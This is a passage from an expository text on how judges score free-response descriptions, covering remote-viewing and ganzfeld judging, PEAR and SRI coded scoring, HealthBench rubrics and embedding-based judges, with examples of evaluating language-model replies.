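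A length limit helps keep one long transcript from dominating the rankings. When judges rank all the transcripts at every place, a long one can rank first almost everywhere and push the right ones down, which makes real differences harder to detect. Language-model judges may also favour long answers for their own sake, which is another reason to keep replies similar in length. When the judge instead has to choose one candidate, a describer gains nothing on average by listing many guesses. If a reply names two of four suppliers at random, it includes the right one half the time, and the judge then picks correctly in half of those cases, so the success rate is still one in four.

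None of these measures shows how much of a description is true. To find that out, a checker has to divide each reply into individual statements after the matching is finished and mark each one as true, false or impossible to check. A reader would then see that the first supplier model had a perfect match but 20 false statements out of 21.

The count needs its own baseline, because a reply full of platitudes will contain hardly any false statements. The evaluator can give the checker each reply twice, once with the right target and once with a decoy, without saying which is which. If 80% of the statements are true of the right target and 78% are true of the decoy, the reply is accurate but contains almost nothing specific. The count still treats rare and common details equally, unless the evaluator gives rare ones more weight.

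## How far human judges differ, and what the judge adds

Two judges can match the same description to different candidates from the same set, so a hit rate depends on the judge as well as on the describer and the choice of targets and decoys. A judge may score at chance because the descriptions contain nothing that identifies the targets, or because the judge missed what was there.

A simple model shows why one score can't separate these possibilities. Suppose a fraction f of the transcripts contains enough information to identify the target, and the judge recognises the right match in a fraction s of those. In all other trials the judge guesses among K candidates. The judge then recognises the match in a fraction r = f × s of all trials, and

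P(hit) = r + (1 − r)/K

With four candidates, a hit rate of 40% gives r = 0.2. This could mean that one transcript in five is informative and the judge never misses one, or that two in five are informative and the judge misses half of them.

If f is zero, r is zero too, and even the best judge can only guess, provided that the experimenter drew the targets at random and nothing leaked. Otherwise, a judge who is good at spotting dates, or at predicting which targets an experimenter would pick, can score well even on empty transcripts. It therefore makes sense to check how able the judge was after a chance score, and what else the judge knew after a high one.

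A second judge can help separate f from s. Suppose two judges work independently on 100 transcripts, with so many candidates that lucky guesses are rare. Each gets 20 right, including 10 that both get right. The second judge therefore finds half of the first judge's correct matches. If that rate holds for all informative transcripts, there are about 40 of them. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The estimate is too low if both judges find the same transcripts easy, which is likely.

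### What experimenters told their judges

Julie Milton's *A Survey of Free-Response Judging Practices* covers the free-response studies that five parapsychology journals had published in full since 1964. An independent judge would have been appropriate in 98 studies, and 57 of them used at least one. Of those 57, 20 relied on a single judge, and the largest panel had eight. Only 10 of the 57 made clear that the judge had relevant experience. Of the other 47, only 12 reported giving the judges any instructions.

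The scales varied just as much. In 16 studies the judges rated a transcript item by item, on scales with 2 to 11 points, and none of these studies calculated how closely two judges' ratings agreed. Scales for rating a whole transcript had from 4 to 101 points. Of the 52 studies that used such a scale, only 14 clearly reported labelling the points. Milton noted that published accounts were brief, so some experimenters may have done more than they reported.

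Experimenters also disagreed about which resemblances should count. Puthoff and Targ thought shape, colour and material were more reliable than names or functions. Sargent and colleagues told judges to give most weight to direct resemblances, followed by shape, association, symbolism and mood. Hearne asked for symbols above all. Stanford chose artists as judges because other researchers had reported that describers often got forms right and meanings wrong.

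These differences could change a match. Price described the swimming pool complex as a water filtration plant with two large pools. A judge who ignored function would have looked for the pools, while one who put literal meaning first might have looked for a waterworks, found none on the list, and chosen the marina.

Milton suggested that the advice partly reflected the kind of response experimenters collected. Those who collect drawings see more similarities in shape, while those who collect spoken descriptions see more similarities in meaning. If so, each rule may work in its own laboratory but not in others. Although a poor rule can cause judges to miss information in the transcripts, it can't create hits. But an experimenter who tries several rules and reports the best one can make a chance result look like a success.

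Few researchers had tested whether instructions help. In one study that Milton describes, describers who judged their own sessions without instructions scored below chance, while two independent judges with full instructions scored above it, a highly significant difference. Palmer, Khamashta and Israelson then gave the same material to two more judges without instructions. These judges scored almost as high as the instructed pair, with average standard scores of 0.29 and 0.37. This undermines the obvious explanation that instructions caused the difference, but it doesn't prove that instructions are useless, because the new judges had discussed free-response judging in a class some months earlier.

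### What the describer can add

A transcript records only what the describer said. Someone who mentions a red shape may also remember that it moved or that it reminded them of a childhood toy, but a judge who reads only the transcript won't know this.

Sondow tested the effect of such omissions in a 1979 ganzfeld experiment with 60 trials and four candidates in each. Two experienced judges each judged half of the trials from plain transcripts, then the other half from transcripts with the describers' personal associations added. The describers also judged their own sessions. The last column of the table gives r, calculated from the scores that Milton reports.

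| Who judged | Hits in 60 trials | Matches recognised rather than guessed (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Judges with transcripts only | 15 | 0% |
| Judges with transcripts and associations | 23 | 18% |
| The describers | 30 | 33% |

Sondow would have reported a failure if she had only the first row, since 15 hits are expected by chance. The last row alone would have led her to report a success that would happen by chance about once in 37,000 attempts.

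The gap between the first two rows is weaker evidence. If the scores came from separate sets of trials, the p-value would be about 0.12 for the difference between 15 and 23, and about 0.005 for the difference between 15 and 30. A proper test would compare the judges trial by trial. The associations are legitimate help only if the describer gives them before seeing the candidates. Afterwards, a toy in one of the pictures may prompt the describer to remember a toy.

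In two dream experiments in Milton's survey, judges also scored higher when they had more information. In one, they correctly matched two of eight dream transcripts, when one was expected by chance, and five of eight after reading interviews about the dreams. But these judges saw the same transcripts twice, and another study had found that scores rose when judges simply judged the same material again. Sondow's design avoided this problem.

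In the other dream experiment, independent judges did better than the describers, the reverse of Sondow's result. The same disagreement appears across the field. Hyman pointed out that ganzfeld researchers got their best results when describers judged their own sessions, while remote viewing researchers believed that outside judges did much better. He took this as a reason to doubt that the two kinds of experiment had found the same thing.

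Scores are also harder to interpret when describers do their own judging. If outgoing people score higher, they may have received more information, or they may have judged more carefully to please the experimenter. An outside judge rules out the second explanation, but outgoing people may still score higher because they describe their impressions more fully.

### Training judges to agree

Boerenkamp trained eight judges to rate how likely a psychic's statements about missing people were to be true of anyone at all. The judges used a four-point scale with every point labelled, and did not match the statements to targets. Each judge rated the first statement alone, and then the group discussed why their ratings differed. They repeated this for each statement so that each judge could see where he or she differed from the others.

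To measure agreement, Boerenkamp randomly divided the judges into two groups of four and compared the groups' average ratings. The correlations ranged from 0.66 to 0.93, which Milton considered high for this field. But averaging four ratings reduces random variation. By the standard formula for this effect, the ratings of two individual judges would have correlated at about 0.33 to 0.77.

Nobody measured the judges' agreement before the training, so the training's effect on it is unknown. The nearest comparison in Milton's survey is a 1968 study by Tart and Smith, in which two untrained judges rated on a three-point scale how likely statements were to be true of a person. They gave the same rating 49% of the time. Judges choosing evenly at random among the three ratings would agree 33% of the time.

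Discussion can also lead judges to share a mistake. If the most confident member of the group believes that symbols matter most, the others may come to agree, and the correlation between their ratings will rise even if the belief is false.

Judges don't always agree with themselves either. Katz, Grgić and colleagues (2021), in *Associative Remote Viewing Projects*, recall an earlier project in which three biologists checked every word and sketch in descriptions of a bacteriophage, a virus that infects bacteria. The researchers lost the rating sheets and asked the biologists to repeat the work about a month later. When the first sheets turned up, they showed that all three had changed some of their answers, and one about half.

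### Rejudging the same trials

In their own study, Katz and colleagues compared judges of *associative remote viewing*, a method of betting on future events. Before a football match, for example, a project manager might let a photograph of a waterfall stand for a home win and one of a bicycle for an away win. After the match, the viewer will see the photograph that stands for the actual result, and he or she tries to describe it in advance. If the judge thinks the description fits the bicycle better, the group bets on an away win. If neither photograph fits clearly better, the judge can pass.

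The team collected 86 completed trials with 220 transcripts. Six people working alone and two pairs judged every trial again, without knowing the results or the original judges' choices. Counting the original, each trial had nine verdicts. All nine agreed in only 6 trials, and eight of the nine agreed in 17.

This agreement is low, but higher than chance would produce. If nine people chose between two photographs by tossing coins, all nine would agree in about 1 of every 256 trials, and exactly eight would agree in about 9 of every 256. Over 86 trials, that is about 0.3 unanimous choices and 3 eight-to-one splits. So the judges were responding to something in the transcripts that they all noticed.

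What they noticed did not help them to predict the results. The table lists the judges by hit rate, leaving out passes. (The identical counts in two pairs of rows are also in the paper.)

| Judge | Experienced | Hits | Misses | Passes | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original judges | Yes | 31 | 17 | 38 | 65% |
| Single judge 4 | Yes | 37 | 26 | 23 | 59% |
| Single judge 1 | Yes | 24 | 20 | 42 | 55% |
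| Single judge 6 | Yes | 19 | 16 | 51 | 54% |
| Pair of friends | Yes | 19 | 16 | 51 | 54% |
| Married couple | No | 29 | 30 | 27 | 49% |
| Single judge 3 | No | 29 | 30 | 27 | 49% |
| Single judge 2 | No | 28 | 31 | 27 | 47% |
| Single judge 5 | No | 30 | 37 | 19 | 45% |

The new judges made 215 correct predictions and 206 wrong ones, a hit rate of 51%, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Judges can agree on a wrong answer. For example, if a transcript mentions wheels, most people will choose the bicycle, even if it stands for a home-team loss and the home team is about to win.

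Because all the judges had the same transcripts, Katz and colleagues concluded that some got more hits through their own ability. But luck alone could explain hit rates ranging from 45% to 59%. With 35 to 67 predictions each, judges who were only guessing would typically score 6 to 8 percentage points above or below 50%. A standard test for differences among the eight new hit rates gives a p-value of about 0.8.

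The original judges did better, but they knew who the viewers were, learned after each trial whether they had been right, and had sometimes chosen the pairs of photographs to suit a viewer's strengths. The comparison is also weaker because the team included one of the five series for its high hit rate and another for its low one. Hit rates selected for being extreme usually move closer to the average when someone else judges the series.

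The five judges with the highest hit rates were all experienced, by the researchers' classification, and the four with the lowest were not. If experience made no difference, this split would occur once in 126 times. However, the researchers made this comparison only after seeing the results. The difference is also modest, with the experienced new judges right 56% of the time and the inexperienced ones 48%. If the same people judged a new batch of trials and kept roughly the same order, that would be much better evidence of skill.

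Working in pairs did not help, as the pairs scored 54% and 49%. One member of a pair admitted sometimes giving way to avoid conflict. Averaging ratings that judges make separately prevents this.

### One judge for a whole programme

The 1995 review for the CIA faced the opposite situation, because Edwin May was apparently the only judge of the SAIC descriptions.

May thought he could judge best because he knew how each viewer expressed things. Suppose a viewer mentions a bridge, and May knows from long experience that this viewer uses the word for anything that stands on water. He can then match the description to a picture of a pier, which a stranger would overlook. In the model, his knowledge raises s. Using such knowledge to find more information in a transcript is legitimate, as long as the knowledge comes from earlier trials.

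Hyman objected that a judge should perhaps not even know whose description he is reading, and that scientists will be reluctant to accept evidence that only one person can extract. He argued that if the descriptions contain real information, other conscientious judges should also match them better than chance, though he did not expect them to do as well as May.

Utts rested much of her case on the consistency of the results. She measured success by an effect size, defined for five candidates as

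Effect size = (3 − average rank of the right target)/√2

Here 3 is the average rank that luck would produce, and √2 is the standard deviation of a single rank. Six expert viewers at SRI had an overall effect size of 0.385. Two of them, viewers 009 and 372, scored 0.35 and 0.34 at SAIC, so the right target had an average rank of about 2.5. Utts argued that a real ability would produce stable results like these. She added that anyone who blamed a flaw in the procedure would have to explain why viewers in Experiment One succeeded with photographs and failed with video clips, although both were handled almost identically.

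The two viewers also tended to do well or badly in the same experiments, with a correlation of 0.90. Utts thought this should be investigated, and suggested that it might be due to the nature of the experiments, a fluke or a problem with the method. The judge, May, could also have produced the correlation if he found some sets of pictures easier to match than others, or judged better in some months than in others.

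Mumford and colleagues considered the unchanging set-up the central weakness. A subtle effect of the viewers, judge, photographs or scoring procedure could have built up over many trials, a risk they called "monomethod bias". They also warned of "criterion contamination", because the judge was also the head of the research and could have influenced the scores unintentionally. The data couldn't rule out the possibility, however unlikely it seemed to them, that the judge himself was producing the effect. Katz and colleagues similarly suggest that judges may use psychic abilities of their own without knowing it.

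The judge could be part of why viewers' results differed, even though the same person judged them. Viewer 389 had an overall effect size of only 0.09 with May as judge, but May knew the viewers and judged them partly through that knowledge, so he may have understood some of them better than others. To separate the viewer's effect from the judge's, several judges would have to rank every viewer's transcripts without knowing whose they were, using more than one set of targets. If viewer 009 scored well with every judge, the judge's familiarity with him would no longer be needed to explain his results, but it would remain a serious possibility if only May could match his descriptions.

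Utts and Hyman also disagreed about what a consistent score could prove. Hyman said that other sciences begin with something people can observe, such as a falling body, while parapsychology has only departures from chance, which may have many causes. Parapsychology also had no experiment that a teacher could give to students and expect to work. In a reply that Mumford and colleagues printed, Utts answered that many accepted effects are statistical. Students could not be expected to repeat the study that linked aspirin to fewer heart attacks, for example, because it followed more than 22,000 men, and the same reduction among a tenth as many would not have been statistically significant.

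Utts was right that a real effect can be so small that only a huge study will detect it. But the aspirin trial also isolated the cause, because its two groups differed only in the pill they received. In remote viewing, the target is drawn at random, so a better-than-chance result shows that something connects the target to the judge's ranking, but not whether the connection runs through the viewer. Utts thought further experiments designed only to prove the effect would waste resources, but Hyman reports that he and Utts both wanted independent judges to go through the SAIC descriptions again before anyone did anything else.

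The lack of a second judge also mattered for intelligence work. A draft of the American Institutes for Research's *An Evaluation of the Remote Viewing Program* (1995) pointed out that nobody had measured whether different analysts would draw the same conclusions from a viewer's report. If their conclusions would differ, an agency can't know how to act on the report.

### When it is fair to screen judges

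Tart defended the Price series by arguing that judges who score at chance may lack skill or motivation. This is possible under the model, since r is zero whenever s is zero, and Sondow's results show that the same sessions can seem uninformative to one judge and informative to another. But Sondow's judges had different information, so her results are weak evidence about skill. Katz and colleagues came closer to testing skill, though most of the variation they found could be luck.

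If failure is the only evidence that a judge is unskilled, the argument cannot be refuted, because failures are blamed on the judge while successes still count as evidence for remote viewing. A researcher who keeps looking for a better judge will also eventually find one who succeeds by chance. If 20 judges independently matched transcripts that contained no information about the targets, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of them would get a p-value of 0.05 or lower.

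Screening judges is legitimate if the researcher does it on separate material, sets the pass mark in advance and reports the chosen judge's result on new transcripts, whatever it is. Even a good judge will score at chance on empty transcripts, unless the screening has picked someone who is good at using leaks. Tart used separate transcripts, but his editing did not rule out that risk.

The harder problem is to find material that tests a judge's skill. A judge's confidence is no guide to that skill. Hyman describes a distinguished professor who judged Marks and Kammann's own remote viewing experiments. The professor had no doubt that the viewers had succeeded, because so many details fitted the places he had matched to their descriptions, but he had matched them to the wrong places. A judge's earlier scores aren't a much better guide. Milton cites a study in which a psychotherapist and a poet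 scored slightly above chance, and a trained psychic scored significantly below it on the same material. She points out that this doesn't show who judged best, because nobody knew whether the describers had been above or below chance.

Researchers can solve this by making descriptions known to contain information. They can ask people who have visited the places to describe them, then keep only one or two true details and add details from elsewhere. They can mix these control descriptions, unmarked, with the real transcripts to test the judge's care as well as skill. They should exclude a judge who can't match the controls before anyone looks at the other results.

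The controls also make a failure informative. Suppose a judge with five candidates recognises 60% of the faint control descriptions but gets only 20 hits on 100 real transcripts, the number expected by chance. The 95% confidence interval for the true hit rate extends up to about 29%, which corresponds to an r of about 0.11. Dividing this by the judge's success rate of 0.6 on the controls gives 0.19. So probably no more than about one in five of the real transcripts was as informative as the controls, and the judge's lack of skill no longer adequately explains the failure.

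An evaluator can do the same in the supplier example by preparing extra replies that hint at a supplier with varying clarity and mixing them with the real ones. If the judge fails on the clear hints, the test gives no information about the model. If the judge can match even the faint hints but not the real replies, few of the real replies can contain hints that are easier to recognise than the faint ones.

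## Scoring by coded features instead of overall impression

A judge who ranks transcripts has to weigh dozens of resemblances at once, and two careful judges can weigh them differently. Some researchers therefore replaced the overall verdict with a fixed list of questions. Someone answers the questions for both the target and the description, and a computer compares the answers. In *Advances in Remote-Viewing Analysis*, May, Utts and colleagues (1990) supported this approach by citing the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who had concluded that people are good at deciding which factors matter in a complex judgement but bad at combining them, and that simple formulas combine them better.

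### Thirty questions about every place

The largest project of this kind was part of Princeton Engineering Anomalies Research (PEAR), a programme that Robert Jahn, then dean of engineering at Princeton University, founded in 1979. The project grew out of Brenda Dunne's experiments in Chicago, which used human judges. When five people rejudged 27 transcripts from those experiments, only about half received consistent ranks. Dunne and Jahn's *Information and Uncertainty in Remote Perception Research* reports everything the programme did to address this inconsistency over some 25 years.

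In a PEAR trial, one volunteer visited a place for about 15 minutes, and another described it from anywhere they liked, usually before anyone had chosen the place. Both then filled in a form with 30 yes-or-no questions, the visitor about the place and the describer about the description, so the method needed no judge. Some questions were factual, such as whether the scene was indoors or had water in it, and others asked for an impression, such as whether it was noisy or quiet.

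The simplest score is the share of questions on which the two forms agree. PEAR's standard method gives more weight to unusual features. Each agreement adds 1 divided by the proportion of places in the collection with that answer, and the total is divided by the highest score possible for the target place.

We can apply this method to the three places from the toy case, using four questions. Suppose that in a large collection of places, 20% are indoors, 20% have water, half have people and half are noisy. Agreeing on "yes" for water then earns 1/0.2 = 5 points, agreeing on "no" earns 1/0.8 = 1.25, and any agreement about people or noise earns 2. The describer of the pool, who mentioned something flat and pale, echoes and a sharp clean smell, fills in the form as follows.

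| Question | Pool | Description | Points available | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors? | Yes | Yes | 5 | 5 |
| Water? | Yes | Yes | 5 | 5 |
| People? | Yes | No | 2 | 0 |
| Noisy? | Yes | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | | | **14** | **12** |

The score is 12/14, or 0.86. The same answers score only 0.31 against both the station (outdoors, dry, crowded and noisy) and the chapel (outdoors, dry, deserted and quiet).

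The station's describer does worse. If the form is marked outdoors, dry, with people and quiet, it scores 0.69 against both the station and the chapel. The description mentioned long parallel lines, which would have led a human judge to the railway, but the form has no question about lines.

PEAR also scored its descriptions against the wrong places in the same way. These 106,602 mismatched scores served as a baseline, with an average of 0.5025 and a standard deviation of 0.1216. The 336 formal trials that used the yes-or-no form averaged 0.5447 against the right places, so weighted agreement was about 54%, compared with 50% for the wrong places. The difference is roughly a third of a standard deviation per trial, but over 336 trials it puts the average 6.4 standard errors above chance (a composite z-score of 6.4).

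The baseline corrects for response bias, because a describer who always answers "outdoors" raises the mismatched scores too. Weighting features by their rarity among the targets corrects for it only partly. Milton points out that the chance of a match also depends on how often people mention a feature. The white noise in ganzfeld experiments often makes people imagine waterfalls, so a match on a waterfall deserves less credit than its rarity among the pictures suggests.

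A habit that the traveller and describer share is harder to remove. Suppose two friends both tick "yes" whenever they are in doubt. The correct pairing compares their forms with each other, while most mismatched pairings compare forms from people who have never worked together, so the friends will beat the baseline without any information about the place. Dunne and Jahn checked for this in the 29 pairs with at least five trials each by comparing each pair's descriptions only with that pair's own places. The results hardly changed, so stable shared habits probably don't explain them.

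That check can't rule out that describers used knowledge about a particular trip. In 211 of the 336 trials, the traveller chose the place while travelling, and a describer who knew the traveller well might guess what sort of place that would be. If such guesses explained the results, the effect should have been larger in those trials. It was instead larger in the trials with randomly drawn places, at 0.52 standard deviations against 0.24, or 0.32 against 0.23 without the unusually successful early trials.

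### An effect that shrank

Over the whole programme, Dunne and Jahn count 653 formal trials and 24 scoring recipes. The composite z-score is 5.418, which would occur by chance about three times in 100 million. The effect size in the table is the average z-score per trial.

| Phase | Trials | Effect size | Composite z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions, answered afterwards from the records | 59 | 0.754 | 5.79 |
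| Yes-or-no questions, answered by participants (earlier trials) | 168 | 0.354 | 4.58 |
| Yes-or-no questions, answered by participants (later trials) | 109 | 0.124 | 1.29 |
| Four possible answers per question | 167 | 0.134 | 1.74 |
| Ten-point scale for each feature | 150 | −0.009 | −0.11 |
| **All trials** | **653** | **0.212** | **5.42** |

Picking the best of many scoring recipes doesn't explain the total z-score. In 1983, five recipes gave z-scores between 6.7 and 7.3 for the same 227 trials, and PEAR adopted the one with the fourth-highest z-score. For the ten-point phase, the total uses the most favourable of six recipes, but using the least favourable would lower the total only from 5.4 to about 5.0.

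The decline is more troubling. The last three phases contain 426 trials, almost two thirds of the total, and on their own give a z-score of about 1.7. PEAR had added the extra answers because participants felt constrained by "yes" and "no", and it expected the new options to strengthen the effect.

Some early descriptions ran to several pages, but Dunne and Jahn noticed that many later ones were only a few phrases explaining the answers on the form. They concluded that participants had learned the questions and were answering them directly, which had turned free description into a multiple-choice test. From this they argued, by analogy with quantum physics, that the more precisely researchers try to measure the effect, the less of it appears. They compared this with the Delphic oracle and the *I Ching*, whose answers are also vague and need interpreting.

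The observation about short descriptions is plausible, but more detailed questions can't be the whole cause. The effect fell from 0.354 to 0.124 while the questions and the scoring stayed the same, and it didn't fall further when participants got four possible answers. The fall from 0.354 could be luck, because chance would produce a difference that large about 6% of the time. The general principle is also hard to test, because a strong result counts as evidence for the effect and a weak one as evidence that measurement suppressed it. A fair test would show the questions in advance to a randomly chosen half of the describers and keep everything else the same.

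A simpler explanation is that artefacts inflated the earlier scores. The largest effect came from the 59 trials that people coded afterwards, and PEAR had developed its questions and methods on those trials. Dunne and Jahn don't say whether the coders knew which description belonged to which place. Coders who knew could have settled doubtful answers in favour of a match. Artefacts in these 59 trials can't explain the whole effect, though, because the other 594 trials still give a z-score of about 3.9.

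Further evidence comes from 52 exploratory trials in which PEAR deliberately broke its own rules, for example by not telling describers who the traveller was or when the visit would take place. The results were at chance. Dunne and Jahn suggest that the effect may require this knowledge, but a describer also needs it to make an informed guess about where a friend is likely to be.

The ten-point phase, which found no effect, had the strictest controls. Participants received no feedback until they had finished a series of five trials, used targets went back into the pool, and the computer compared each description only with places from the same series. These rules prevent several of the information leaks that critics had found in other remote viewing experiments. However, most of the decline came before PEAR introduced them, so they can't fully explain it. Blind coders could still recode the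 early transcripts to test whether the early results were an artefact.

PEAR adopted some of these restrictions in response to critics. In 1992 George Hansen, Jessica Utts and Betty Markwick published a critique of the experiments in the *Journal of Parapsychology*, and the PEAR team replied in the same volume. Utts was herself sympathetic to the field. Dunne and Jahn call most of the critique's points "irrelevant, incorrect" or already answered. They say that preparing the reply dampened enthusiasm for the trials with four possible answers, and that the critique led them to impose "unnecessary constraints" on the final phase. If the constraints were unnecessary, the results should have survived them. The effect was already weak, so the null result doesn't prove the critics right, but it gave PEAR no evidence against them either.

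### Accuracy, reliability and the figure of merit

SRI obtained Princeton's computer programs and adapted the method for the Defense Intelligence Agency. In *An Automated RV Evaluation Procedure*, May, Humphrey and Puthoff (1985) explain that remote viewers tended to add things that weren't there. An intelligence analyst needs to know how much of a report to believe, but the Princeton scores took little account of invented details. In the four-question example, a describer who wrongly puts water at the station loses only 1.25 points, because most places are dry.

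SRI wrote 20 new questions for a pool of 112 photographs from *National Geographic* and scored only the features that the viewer said were present. A correct claim earns 1 divided by the share of photographs with that feature, and a false claim loses the same amount. Twelve of the photographs contained a volcano, so mentioning one gains or loses about 9.3 points. A claim raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong, however rare the feature.

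May and colleagues also wanted a score that didn't depend on the other targets. A good description of a flat, empty desert fits every flat, empty desert in the pool, so any comparison with the other photographs would make a trainee's good work look poor. They defined three quantities:

Accuracy = correct features in the description / all features in the target

Reliability = correct features in the description / all features in the description

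Figure of merit = accuracy × reliability

A viewer who recited the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would get a low figure of merit, because the response would mention every feature of the target and so have perfect accuracy, but it would have almost no reliability. The figure would also be low for a viewer who said one correct word, since accuracy would be low despite perfect reliability.

Unlike blind matching, this scoring penalises false statements. In the earlier example of the two supplier models, one reply contained the supplier's name and 20 false statements, and the other contained only the statement that training made the model favour a supplier. If the evaluator's list contains two facts, the supplier's name and the influence of training, each reply gets one right and has an accuracy of 0.5. The first reply has a reliability of 1/21 and a figure of merit of 0.02. The second has a reliability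 of 1 and a figure of merit of 0.5, so it ranks above the first, whereas blind matching ranks it below.

The second reply would also score 0.5 against every other model in the experiment. A figure of merit must therefore be compared with scores against the wrong targets to show that a description contains anything specific. The SRI report used a related control, computer-generated random answers with the same overall frequencies as real viewers' answers. The random answers had an average figure of merit of 0.132, and a session had to exceed 0.417 to be significant.

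The report also calculated the figure of merit for single features. The target showed a city in 4 of one viewer's 22 sessions, and the viewer mentioned a city in 3 of those 4 and in no others. This gives an accuracy of 0.75, a reliability of 1 and a figure of merit of 0.75, and May and colleagues called the viewer particularly adept at cities. Three random mentions would all be right once in 385 attempts. But the city was the best of 20 features, and the chance that at least one of them would do this well by luck could be as high as 5%.

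Coding doesn't remove human judgement either, because someone still has to decide whether a sketch shows a hill. Three analysts coded all the photographs and 36 descriptions, and SRI compared the resulting scores with a panel's ratings of how good the descriptions were. The scores correlated significantly with the ratings only when the same analyst had coded both the photographs and the descriptions. One analyst may tick a feature at the slightest hint and another only when it is obvious, so comparing their forms mostly measures that difference. Even with the same analyst, the correlations were modest, from 0.34 to 0.57, and the three analysts had also sat on the panel.

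By 1990 the group had replaced yes-or-no coding with *fuzzy sets*, in which something can belong partly to a set, with a value between 0 and 1. A description that says "water" gets 1 for water, while a rough sketch of what might be waves gets perhaps 0.3. May and colleagues used a list of 131 features, from vertical lines to harbours. The values for descriptions stood for a coder's confidence that a feature was mentioned, but the values for photographs stood for its visual importance. Because these measures differ, they counted every feature with an importance of at least 0.2 as fully present in the photograph and ignored the rest.

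In the best of six sessions, the target was a city with some water, and 22 of its features passed the threshold. The values for the description added up to 21.2, of which 12.6 belonged to features in the photograph. The accuracy was 12.6/22 = 0.573, the reliability was 12.6/21.2 = 0.594, and the figure of merit was 0.340. The description lost reliability for details such as a wide open space, which the coders found clearly in the drawings but hardly at all in the photograph.

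When this description was scored against all 200 photographs in the pool, only two others fitted it at least as well as its target did. In the other sessions, a higher figure of merit didn't always mean a better rank. One description had a figure of merit of 0.205 and its target ranked 31st, while another had only 0.165 but its target ranked 13th. The second description fitted its target less well but distinguished it better from the other photographs. The combined p-value for the six ranks was 0.052.

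To check whether the figures made sense, the team asked 37 SRI staff to mark on a 10-centimetre line how well each description fitted its target. The average ratings rose and fell with the figures of merit. This is limited support, because all six sessions came from one viewer and the coding was done afterwards, so knowledge of the targets could have influenced it. The team didn't yet recommend the method for scoring. Coding a long series took a lot of work, and the result only approximated what people could judge directly.

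They also recognised that a list of features loses the connections between them. If a target contains a red box, a description of a red car and a brown box gets credit for both "red" and "box". Text embeddings, which represent a whole passage as a list of numbers, can preserve some of these connections.

The team considered the method ready for one purpose, choosing decoys. They scored each photograph as if it were a description of another, and the resulting figure of merit measured how alike the two were. They used these scores to sort the 200 photographs into 19 groups, such as waterfalls, deserts and islands, so that experimenters could take decoys from different groups. LFR, a parapsychology laboratory, later used the figure of merit to rate descriptions, as Star Gate had.

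### Rubrics for model answers

Evaluators of language models now use a similar method. Instead of giving a long answer a single overall mark, a grader checks it against a *rubric*, a list of points considered one by one. A well-documented example is HealthBench, which Rahul Arora, Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 different criteria for judging a model's next reply.

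The Princeton group used the same 30 questions for every place, whereas each HealthBench conversation has its own list of criteria. The physicians also set the weights. Each criterion carries between -10 and 10 points, with negative points for things the reply should avoid. For a question about chest pain, one criterion might give 10 points for advising an emergency call, and another might take away 8 for recommending rest. A language model, GPT-4.1, checks which criteria the reply meets. The score is the sum of the points for those criteria divided by the highest possible total. If 20 points are available, a reply that earns 14 and loses 8 scores 30%.

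Weights based on importance suit medicine better than weights based on rarity, because advice to call an ambulance may be common, but leaving it out can be fatal. However, importance weights depend on the physicians' judgement, while anyone can recalculate rarity weights from how often each feature occurs.

HealthBench checked its grader, GPT-4.1, by comparing the model's decisions with those of physicians on the same criteria. Their agreement was 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect, about the same as the agreement among physicians. This shows that the model can apply a criterion roughly as a doctor would, but the comparison didn't test whether the list of criteria includes everything that matters.

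A fixed list works best for omissions, because its author can write down what a good reply should contain but not every mistake a model might make. A reply that meets all the positive criteria can still score 100% even if it gives a dangerous drug dose that no criterion mentions. The figure of merit has the same weakness, since its reliability component counts only false features on the list. An evaluator can reduce the problem by asking a second grader to look for false statements without a list.

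Grading replies against the rubrics for different conversations would also provide a useful mismatched baseline. A plainly worded reply that advises seeing a doctor would probably still earn some points under the wrong rubric. Those points may be worth awarding, but they don't show that the model understood this patient's question.

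## Language models and text embeddings as judges

HealthBench's grader checks whether a reply meets one criterion at a time. A machine can also do the blind judge's whole task, deciding which of several targets a description fits best. A program can convert the texts into numbers and calculate how similar they are, or a language model can read the description and the candidates and choose the best match.

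### Two kinds of machine judge

An embedding model is a neural network that turns a passage of text into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Its training gives passages with related meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The dot product a · b is the sum of the products of each number in one vector and the number in the same position in the other. The lengths of the vectors are |a| and |b|. The cosine similarity, a · b / (|a| |b|), is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

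Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. In the toy case, suppose a model assigns the vector (3, 4) to the description that mentions echoes and a sharp, clean smell. The pool gets (4, 3), the chapel (0, 5) and the station (5, 0). All four vectors have length 5, so each similarity is a · b divided by 25. For the pool, this is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3)/25 = 24/25, or 0.96. The chapel scores 0.80 and the station 0.60, so the pool is the closest match.

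Each score depends on only two passages, so the order of the candidates doesn't affect it. But a single vector has to summarise a whole passage. A telling detail can have little effect on the score when it appears among twenty irrelevant ones, and "no water anywhere" may end up close to a description of a lake.

A language-model judge reads the description, the candidates and the instructions together. It can follow instructions such as Puthoff and Targ's advice to trust descriptions of shape more than descriptions of function, and it can choose one candidate, rank them all or rate each. But its judgment can depend on irrelevant features of the prompt, such as which candidate comes first.

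### Ten dreams judged by embeddings

*Future dreams of electric sheep* (Mossbridge, Green and colleagues, 2025) used embeddings to judge an experiment on precognition. The only participant was co-author Dave Green, an artist who can enter lucid dreams (dreams in which he knows he is dreaming) almost at will and who wakes up and sketches what he saw.

Green completed ten trials between April and July 2023, in two sets of five. In each dream he tried to look at a phone or computer and see the target he would receive the next day. In the morning he emailed his description and drawings to Chris French, a psychologist sceptical of precognition. After receiving them, French used random numbers to pick one of 478 stories, mostly about news events, from an online collection for remote viewers. He sent the story to Green, who studied it for between five minutes and more than two hours. After the last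 trial, the team removed dates and sequence numbers from the descriptions and shuffled them. The five targets in each set served as one another's decoys, so chance would produce an average of two hits in ten trials.

The team tried five embedding models, two from OpenAI and one each from Nomic, Snowflake and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. ChatGPT-4o first wrote captions for the drawings and photographs. Each model compared four combinations of material, such as the dream text with the story text, or the drawings with the photographs.

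| Judge | Hits in 10 trials |
|---|---|
| Two people familiar with Green's dreams | 3 |
| Ten online workers per dream | 1 |
| Best embedding models, each on its best material | 5 |
| Average of all five models on the best material | 3.8 |

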